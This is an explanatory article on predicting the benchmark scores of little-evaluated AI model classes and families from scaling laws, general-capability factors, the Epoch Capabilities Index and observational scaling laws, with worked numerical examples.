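# Predicting the capabilities of rarely studied AI model classes from evidence on common ones

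## What counts as a rarely studied model class, and what is being predicted

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most published scores are for large language models built on the transformer (the neural-network design behind most chatbots), and most of those models come from a few developers. People who have to judge other systems usually extrapolate from these well-measured models. How well that works depends on how closely the new system resembles them and how many measurements of it exist.

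Suppose a company that has never published an evaluation releases a language model for download. The release page gives the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), a rough amount of training text, and little else. An analyst at a government institute has a week to say how well the model writes code, whether it is nearly as good at chemistry as the best systems, and how sure she is. She can perhaps afford to run five of the hundreds of benchmarks in use. The company has also announced a version ten times larger, which nobody can test because it does not exist yet.

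### How far a model lies from the well-measured ones

A model family is a set of models that are produced with one recipe and differ mainly in size and amount of training data, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which models in a family share an architecture and a mix of training data and differ only in size and number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). A model class is broader and includes all models that share an architecture, a training objective or a kind of data. A class or family is rarely studied if it has few published evaluations, even if it has millions of users.

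The analyst's model may be an ordinary transformer from an unfamiliar family. Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, is an example, since it is often its developer's only entry in tables where OpenAI has many. She can give such a model the same tests as any other chatbot, but she does not know how good the developer's data and training methods are.

Models with a different architecture or training objective are further from the common ones. Mamba, a state-space model, processes text by updating a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer attends to the earlier tokens. Diffusion language models are trained to restore text that has been partly masked or corrupted, instead of the usual objective of predicting the next token. The same benchmarks apply to these models, but the relation between the amount of training and the scores may be different.

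Most language-model benchmarks also can't be used on models built for other kinds of data. Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids, and vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. *vla-eval* (2026) covers more than 509 of these robot models and 17 benchmarks, and reports that 81% of the models have results on a single benchmark, 6% on three or more, and only three models on five or more. A forecaster therefore has much less evidence about robot models than about language models. A system can also differ from common models in several ways at once, as a diffusion model of proteins does in both its method and its data.

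### Three forecasting tasks

When a model has no measurements, the analyst has only what the developer discloses. A table of other models' scores helps very little. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, a method that predicts the missing entries in such a table. The paper's reference point for a model with no visible scores is the median of the other models' scores on that benchmark. A better prediction requires information from outside the table, such as the model's size.

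If she runs her five benchmarks, the task becomes predicting the remaining scores from those seed scores. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases of this task in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. The model may have answered a few questions from the benchmark of interest, or only questions from other benchmarks. Both cases are easier than predicting scores for a model that has answered no questions on any benchmark.

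For the announced larger version, the analyst has to predict capabilities from smaller related models instead. The analyst may have plenty of measurements of those models, but none at the larger scale.

### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Developers usually forecast a larger model's loss before its benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. For a standard language model, it is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. If that probability is one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

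A model's loss depends on the unit it is averaged over. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token, against 10.86 for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. Per word, the figures are 8.79 and 12.29. The newer model's perplexity is therefore about half the older one's per token, but about 72% of it per word. Model families split text into tokens differently, so comparing their losses requires a common unit. There may be no common unit across kinds of data, because a loss on amino acids and a loss on English sentences measure different things.

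Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For a transformer the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four on the way back, when the training procedure works out how to adjust each parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens thus takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

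Even among transformers, some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those N should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 33.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or score from model size, training data or training compute. Choshen and colleagues use a common form, which in slightly simplified notation is

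L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and their exponents, α and β, determine how fast. If α = 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size term by 10^0.3, or about 2.

The logarithm of the size term is log A − α log N, which is a straight line when plotted against log N. The exponent α determines the line's slope, and A determines its height. A, E and B are all part of the family's offset, meaning how well the family does at a given scale. Two families with equal exponents and different offsets give parallel lines.

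The two kinds of mistake affect forecasts differently. If the analyst sets A 20% too high, the size term is 20% too high at every scale. If she sets α too low by 0.05, the error grows as she extrapolates further, reaching about 26% (a factor of 100^0.05) over a hundredfold increase in size and about 58% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

The accuracy of scaling laws is also limited. Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 of them to data from 485 models. Training the same model again from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%, and they estimate that the best error one can typically expect is about 4%. Fitting a law is still more accurate than assuming that the large model will be no better than the best small one, an assumption that gave an average error of 18%.

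### Benchmark scores and the logit

The analyst's employer wants to know what share of the programming problems the model will solve, rather than its loss. That share is a benchmark score, usually a fraction between 0 and 1. Such scores do not follow a straight line for long. A weak model scores near zero, or near 25% if it guesses among four options, and much extra training may have little effect on the score. Then the score climbs, and it flattens again as the model nears a perfect score. A straight line through the steep middle part would soon predict more than 100%.

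The standard fix is to convert each score p to its logit, log(p/(1−p)), which maps the range between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so the step from 90 to 99 is larger than the step from 50 to 90. That seems right, since going from 90 to 99 removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, while going from 50 to 90 removes four fifths.

A forecaster can then draw a straight line in logits and convert it back to percentages, which produces an S-curve. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the logit. A model at 50% would move to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 to 7, even though the trend in logits is a straight line.

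Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the logit with six alternatives, including raw scores. For the method they adopted, the logit modestly reduced the median percentage error, from 8.25% with raw scores to 7.77%, and another S-shaped transformation did about as well. The exact curve seems to matter less than whether it respects the scores' limits. BenchPress leaves chess-style ratings untransformed because they have no ceiling at 100.

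A forecast of a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, is incomplete unless it specifies the test conditions. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B, an early open model, has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the tests used different software. A forecaster who learns from published scores can at best predict the next published score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their predictions are about the scores that would be published, which may differ from the results of a controlled rerun.

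### How uneven the record is

The BenchPress data show most clearly how few of the possible scores are available. In May 2026 the raw table held 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which makes 59,408 possible scores, and the researchers found 4,493 of them, or 7.6%. By late August the table had 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores, which filled only about 4.3% of the cells. The share fell even though the number of scores had nearly doubled, because the number of benchmarks had more than doubled and the number of models had also grown.

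For their experiments, Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight models. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Five developers account for three quarters of the models: OpenAI has 20, Google 12, Anthropic and Alibaba 11 each, and DeepSeek nine. Cohere, ByteDance and Mistral have one each, and the analyst's company would have none.

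The pattern is much the same in the larger public store that Batzner and colleagues maintain. It covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, yet five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated models. Helm and colleagues examined the part of that store that records individual answers, which covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. They found results for 15% of the model-benchmark pairs, and 59% of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common. An evaluator can compare two such models only through a chain of other models.

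Even 22,235 is small next to the number of models in circulation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. Many repositories can belong to one family, because a single popular model can have hundreds of compressed or lightly retrained copies. There must be far fewer separate recipes than repositories, though nobody seems to know how many.

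### Why the gaps are not random

The empty cells do not fall at random, so the filled ones are not a fair sample, and the problem is more than a lack of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, which breaks an assumption behind the usual mathematical guarantees for filling in a table.

Part of the reason is that a model is unlikely to enter such a table if its competitors don't cite it. BenchPress started from a few famous recent models, added every competitor mentioned in their release documents, and repeated the process until no new names appeared. It then searched a fixed list of leaderboards.

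Developers also choose which results to publish, and have little reason to advertise a benchmark on which their model does badly. The benchmarks in common use change over time, so new models often come with results on different benchmarks from older ones. Wu and colleagues found that popular models on Hugging Face had longer descriptions and more links to code and papers. Causation could run in either direction, but obscure models tend to lack the background information a forecaster would use when benchmark results are missing. The study probably misses the most obscure models, because it kept only the 66,909 repositories with at least two likes, out of 967,002 that met its age and size requirements.

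The difficulty of testing at scale and gaps in tooling also leave some model classes rarely studied. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the large number of models, their varied architectures and the constant arrival of new ones as obstacles to testing downloadable models at scale. Batzner and colleagues' store is strongest on text and only partly supports systems that handle other kinds of data. BenchPress has not been tested on audio, robotics or scientific simulators.

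Information about scale is also missing, which matters most when there are no scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had parameter counts for only 25 of their 84 models, even though those models are among the best documented in the world. The compute formula can't be used without the parameter count, N.

Researchers normally test a prediction method by hiding known scores and trying to recover them. Those scores are known because somebody had a reason to produce and publish them, so good results on them are weaker evidence that the method works for models nobody tested. Any statistical correction needs assumptions about why the other scores are missing.

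### Three views of how far predictions carry

The simplest position is that all models follow one trend, so a forecaster can predict a new system's expected performance from its scale and the curve for existing models. A more cautious position is that model families share a trend but differ in efficiency. The forecaster could then take the slope from well-studied models and use a few measurements of the new family to find its offset. The most demanding position is that each class must be measured on its own, because the exponent or even the shape of the curve may differ. This requires results at several scales from within the class.

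The scaling-law evidence is mixed. Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants in their formula often differ greatly between model families. But when they took the two constants that govern model size from earlier work and fitted only the other three, the predictions were still accurate for most families, sometimes with data from a single training run. The clear exception was T5-Pile, a family of encoder-decoder models, which use one network to process the input and another to generate the output.

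## The view that one trend serves all models

The analyst's quickest option is to estimate her model's overall capability and predict its other abilities from the curves for models that others have already measured, ignoring where her model came from and how it works. This works if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and if she can infer a model's overall capability from something she can easily look up or measure. There is a lot of evidence that both conditions hold among transformer language models.

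### Evidence for a general ability

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether a few underlying abilities can explain people's scores on many tests. For AI systems, the method starts from a score matrix, a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The researcher rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and the same spread as the others, then computes the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of rescaled scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together.

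Next she supposes that each model has a latent capability g, an unobserved ability that drives its scores. Its rescaled score on benchmark j is then

z_j = λ_j g + e_j,

where λ_j, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on g, and e_j is whatever g does not explain. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the observed correlations at once. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that g accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81%. If the leftover parts still correlate with each other, she adds another factor.

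Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, while in human samples it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

The 12 tests were less varied than 12 separate benchmarks would be, since nine were subsets of MMLU. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. A single factor also fitted the data poorly, and Ilić and Gignac had to add a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

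The scores on a typical test in this study had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the analyst knew a model's general ability exactly, the remaining spread would be roughly 20 × √(1 − 0.656), or 12 points. That is clearly better than guessing the average, but not precise enough to tell her whether the model is nearly as good at chemistry as the best systems.

An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found more than one ability in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standardised set of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51,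 but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could easily be zero. The analysis had almost as many tasks as models, and its fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index for which Ilić and Gignac treat 0.95 as acceptable. A second statistical method gave much the same three groups of tasks.

Newer data look more like a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, in which one factor explained 75% of the variance and every loading was above 0.76. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. If maths and coding were largely separate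 abilities, one would expect pairs in the same category to correlate more strongly.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations among all six major benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so a single low value isn't strong evidence. The number of factors depends on which tests are included. BenchPress, the method described earlier for filling in missing scores, uses two factors.

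### Compute as the only input

A general factor is useful to the analyst only if she can find out where her model stands on it. With no scores at all, the obvious candidate is training compute. David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested a law that pools every family. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write laws of this kind as

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) σ(α_j + β_j log C).

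C is training compute, σ converts a logit back into a score, and γ_j is the score expected from guessing on benchmark j. Owen's best versions set γ_j to zero or used a similar adjustment. Each benchmark has its own offset α_j and slope β_j, but all model families share them. Two models with equal training compute therefore get the same predictions, regardless of who trained them or how well.

Suppose that on a benchmark where guessing scores 0%, models trained with 10²⁴ operations score 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the logit. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example used 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so its predicted logit is log₁₀(0.72), or −0.14, which is a score of 46%. The only facts about the model used in this forecast are its parameter count and number of training tokens.

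Raw compute can be misleading because developers often train a small model on far more text than would be most efficient, so that it takes little compute to run afterwards. To correct for this, Owen used a standard scaling law to predict the loss from the model's actual size and data, then replaced raw compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) write that Owen could predict aggregate performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. They also fitted an S-curve from scaled compute to scores on six benchmarks, ignoring model family, and used it to predict the scores of models released after those in the fit. The root-mean-square error, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, was 10.2 percentage points, compared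 with 14.6 when they used release date alone.

Knowing a model's family may do little to improve predictions on some benchmarks. Polo and colleagues mainly advocate a law with a separate offset for each family, but they found similar errors on a subset of benchmarks when all families shared one offset. Their shared version used model size and training tokens separately, though, while Owen's used only training compute, which combines the two.

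A pooled compute law also goes out of date, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute and performed similarly. With the slope in the example above, a pooled law that put GPT-5 at 50% would put Grok 4 at 67%.

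### One scale for models that took different tests

Often the compute figure isn't public, but the model has a few scores. Those scores may be on different benchmarks from everyone else's, so averaging them would reward whoever sat the easiest tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. The formula in the *Rosetta Stone* paper is

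score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m now stands for the capability of model m, not for compute. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A small example shows how models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be placed on one scale. In it, every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on that benchmark, so A's capability is 2. A scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model B was not tested on the easy benchmark but scored 73% on the harder one, so B's capability is 3. The formula predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

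Real slopes differ and real scores are noisy, so software adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the observed ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit has 253 free values, so there are only about five scores for each.

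The published index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that produces a range of plausible values along with each estimate. Epoch AI also publishes the curves that the one-trend view needs to convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark.

The single capability number predicts benchmark scores well for such a simple measure. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variance, and 0.71 for those with more than 25. These predictions had an advantage, because the capabilities were estimated partly from the same scores they were used to predict.

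Ho and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the index with a measurement from outside it, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The index predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Combining many tests seems to capture something that a typical single test misses.

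For a model with few scores, though, the method relies on a strong assumption. If the analyst has a single score p, the formula gives

C_m = D_b + logit(p)/α_b.

Any unusual strength on that benchmark raises C_m and therefore every other prediction. Suppose her model is unusually good at code and scores 73% on a coding benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1. The formula puts its capability at 3. If its level on everything else is 2, she will predict 73% on an equally hard chemistry benchmark where it would score 50%. Four more coding benchmarks would probably repeat the error, so she would do better to spread her five tests over different subjects.

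For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed the rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models had estimated capabilities well above or below what one would expect. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a minimum of four benchmarks for the current index. The choice of benchmarks also matters, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates models' capabilities from tests in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

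Most rarely studied models never reach this stage. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models and avoided any that developers had tuned heavily for one benchmark. Just over half of the models in their data met Epoch's criteria for a notable model, such as a large training cost or more than a million monthly users. The good fit therefore applies to prominent general-purpose models.

### Forecasting from the calendar

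Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict the future scores of frontier models, meaning the best available at a given date or amount of compute. They compared six methods. Two fitted an S-curve directly from compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four fitted a straight line from the input to an intermediate measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score.

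One intermediate measure, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, and it plays much the same role as a general factor. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A model's rating rises when people choose its answer.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The errors on frontier models, with scores running from 0 to 1, were as follows.

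| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 was the most accurate method. For their forecasts, the researchers used the second most accurate, which goes from release date to Elo to benchmark score, because nearly all public frontier models have Elo ratings while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Developers had also stopped disclosing training compute for most frontier models. The ranking of the six methods is uncertain, since each period contains few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

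The researchers forecast how well agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks, would do on three tests: SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks). An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low forecast for simple scaffolds and a high one for the best available.

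Depending on the scaffold, the forecasts for January 2026 were 54% or 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% or 66% on Cybench. The only forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches human experts. The 33-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is several times the typical error in the backtest, so a forecaster could judge the model's ability correctly and still miss its score badly by assuming the wrong scaffold.

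It is hard to say whether these forecasts came true. Public leaderboards mostly show results from strong scaffolds, so a fair check of the low forecasts would mean running 2026 models with the same simple scaffold. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified is also hard to check, because the benchmark rejects some correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) summarises an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI published that February. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them.

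That is about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and failed all of these would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. The 84% isn't a strict limit, because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. A result of 87%, or one a few points lower, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the trend in ability had held.

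Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all their data came from before reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. Ho and colleagues later found that a straight line through the frontier up to September 2024 would have given slightly low predictions for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model. The general trend therefore held with a modest error through a substantial change in method, although reasoning models are still language models and not a distant class.

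None of this helps the analyst much with an obscure model. The straight line from date to Elo describes the best models of each period, and hers may be well below them. When Pimpale and colleagues tested four predictors on all models, not just frontier ones, release date was the worst. At most, the release date gives her a rough upper limit on the model's capability.

### Extending the trend to unlike models

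A correlation between two benchmarks depends on the models in the sample as well as on the benchmarks. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabulary grow with age, but shoe size is not a sound basis for estimating an adult's vocabulary. Similarly, if language models differ mainly in how much compute and good data went into them, most of their scores will rise together. We can't infer from this how a model that differs in some other way will score.

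A small example comes from Burnell and colleagues' data, which list GPT-3 ada and its InstructGPT counterpart at the same size. Only the InstructGPT model had further training to follow instructions. On scales where the average model is at 0, the two models had almost the same scores for reasoning (−0.57 and −0.54) and comprehension (−2.22 and −2.02), but on language modelling GPT-3 ada scored −0.51 and the InstructGPT model −4.00. The further training had apparently damaged one ability and left the other two almost unchanged. The practical harm may be small, since few users care about raw text prediction in a chatbot, but anyone who had inferred the InstructGPT model's language modelling ability from its reasoning and comprehension scores would have been badly wrong.

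The large samples also contain less variety than their size suggests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed 85% of them as near-duplicates or otherwise unusable, partly by comparing names. Many related models probably remained, since the median model had 7.24 billion parameters, very close to the size of Mistral 7B, which many people have retrained and shared under new names. Hundreds of variants of a few transformers can establish a pattern among transformers very precisely but provide little evidence about a diffusion model.

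Defenders of a single trend can reasonably reply that an unusual architecture may get less ability from the same compute, but that this no longer matters once someone has measured the ability itself. Pimpale and colleagues deliberately use inputs that require no knowledge of a model's architecture or exact training procedure. In the index formula, a state-space model may have a lower C_m than a transformer trained with the same compute. If the curves from C_m to the scores are the same for both, the analyst does not need a class label.

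Researchers could test this reply by placing models of an unusual class on the scale using half of their benchmark scores, then predicting the other half. If class is irrelevant, the predictions for each benchmark should be too high for some models and too low for others. If the class consistently does worse than predicted at, say, recalling long passages, knowing the class adds information that C_m lacks. Similar patterns already appear between developers. Claude models do better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If transformers from different companies can differ in this way, models with different architectures may well do so too, though nobody can infer from this how large the differences would be.

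The reply also means that the analyst can't forecast a score from the release page alone. If class can affect how much ability a given amount of compute produces, she has to run some benchmarks first, and she can't run any on the announced larger version. Polo and colleagues caution that the most flexible form of their law is not guaranteed to work for a model very different from those used to fit it. A protein model can't take any of the tests that define C_m, so the scale offers no starting point for a forecast.

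## The view that families share a trend but differ in efficiency

Models trained with nearly the same compute can have very different scores, which a law based on compute alone cannot predict. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected results for 77 language models on eight standard benchmarks. The table below shows five of the models and four of the benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible end to a description of an everyday scene, and XWinograd tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences from several languages.

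| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | XWinograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 21.6 | 25.6% | 70.3% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| Phi-2 | 22.7 | 57.9% | 74.9% | 49.4% | 52.7% |
| OPT-66B | 71.3 | 27.0% | 76.3% | 1.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 72.0 | 41.8% | 71.8% | 23.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0 | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% | 75.5% |

Pythia 12B and Phi-2 were trained with almost the same compute. Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU, while Pythia 12B scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Any law that predicted the same MMLU score for both would be wrong by at least 16 points for one of them. Yet their HellaSwag scores differ by less than five points, and Pythia is well ahead on XWinograd.

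A forecaster who accepts these differences can still learn from other families if the families differ only in efficiency and share the same abilities and the same relationship between abilities and scores.

### From compute to capabilities to new tasks

The 77 models came from 21 families and were all base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues first reduced each model's eight scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, which also produces the PC-1 measure described earlier. Each component accounts for as much as possible of the variation left by those before it. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives more weight to maths and programming, and the third is mostly about programming.

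In slightly changed notation, the equation for this step is

B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m.

B_{i,m} is the error rate of model m on benchmark i, S_m is the list of the model's three capabilities, and γ_i is the list of three weights for that benchmark. The dot means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding the results. Software estimates the weights from the whole table, then uses them to calculate a model's capabilities from its scores. This doesn't require knowing how the developer trained the model, so it also works for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

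The next equation links capabilities to compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f.

C_m is the model's training compute and f is its family. Together, the slope θ_f and offset ν_f describe how efficiently the family turns compute into each capability. Ruan and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the first component with an R² above 0.9 within families that used a consistent recipe, including BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, and StarCoder, which was trained mostly on code. This isn't a very demanding test, because many families have only three to five models, and a straight line usually fits so few steadily rising points well.

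The last equation predicts the error rate E_m on a new task, such as an agent test that few models have taken:

logit(E_m) ≈ w · S_m + c.

The weights w and the constant c have no subscript f, which is the central assumption of the whole approach. If two models have the same capabilities, they should do equally well on the new task, whichever family they come from. Putting the capability line into this equation gives

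logit(E_m) ≈ (w · θ_f) log C_m + (w · ν_f + c),

so each family has an ordinary S-curve in compute, with its own slope and its own offset.

Ruan and colleagues also convert capabilities into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match them. A rough version of this calculation uses the scores of Llama 2 7B and 70B, corrected for guessing. On MMLU, Phi-2 performed like a Llama 2 model trained with about 14 times Phi-2's compute. The ratio was only about 2 on HellaSwag. A family's efficiency therefore differs by capability, and a new developer's strong exam results may not carry over to everyday common sense.

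Phi is an outlier in Ruan and colleagues' data. They suggest that this is partly because its compute figure leaves out the operations other models used to generate Phi's synthetic training text. They also acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data. Contamination would make a model look more efficient on the affected benchmarks and wrongly raise its forecast scores on others.

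### Predictions of stronger and later models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 weaker models, which used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the results of the 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Earlier researchers had called these abilities emergent because they seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. With many more models on the plot, the jumps looked like steep but smooth S-curves. Predictions based on capabilities had much lower errors than predictions based on compute.

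The arithmetic tasks would have been too easy to predict because too many of the 47 models had near-perfect scores. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the compute limit for those tasks to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from the inputs because it may require the same arithmetic.

For agents, they held out the best 10% of models on each of two test suites. They predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, from models that scored more than 10 points lower. The predictions were close, and programming ability had a large weight in the fit. But one or two target models per suite is very little evidence.

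A preregistered test protects better against choosing a method after seeing the answers. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to check them against models that did not exist yet. By 1 September they had gathered 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. They report that the predictions extrapolated accurately to these models. The 20 included Jamba, which combines transformer and Mamba layers, but one model is weak evidence about hybrids in general.

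All of these forecasts started from the target model's own scores on standard benchmarks, so they test the equation that predicts performance on a new task from capabilities, but leave the line relating compute to capability largely untested. An analyst who has run standard benchmarks on her model could use the method to estimate how it would perform as an agent. She has no scores for the announced version that is ten times larger, so she would need the family's line to estimate its capabilities. She can't fit that line from one model because the line has both a slope and an offset.

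The method can also help predict how well-known models will do on a new benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found that fitting the curves to 12 well-chosen models gave much the same result as using all 47. Someone who designs a test for a neglected skill could run it on those 12 and get a rough forecast for every model whose standard scores are available. The forecast would still apply only to models whose skills combine in familiar ways.

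### One slope for every family

Polo and colleagues object that giving every family its own slope makes the law hard to fit, and impossible to fit when only one model of the family is available. Their law, Sloth, keeps the separate offsets but uses the same slopes for all families. With the notation above, its basic form is

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) σ(λ_j · S + b_j),

S_k = α_{f,k} + β_{k1} log N + β_{k2} log D + β_{k3} (log N)(log D).

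As in Owen's law, γ_j is the guessing score. S is the model's list of skills, λ_j gives the weight of each skill on benchmark j, and b_j sets the benchmark's difficulty. Only the offset α_{f,k} depends on the family. It accounts for everything other than model size and the amount of data, such as the quality of the text and any further training.

In an invented example with one skill, suppose the shared part of the formula gives a developer's small model a skill of 0.4, but its benchmark scores imply 0.9. The family's offset is then 0.5, which accounts for whatever the analyst doesn't know about the recipe. If the shared part gives the large model 2.0, Sloth adds this offset to predict a skill of 2.5, then converts that into a score for every benchmark.

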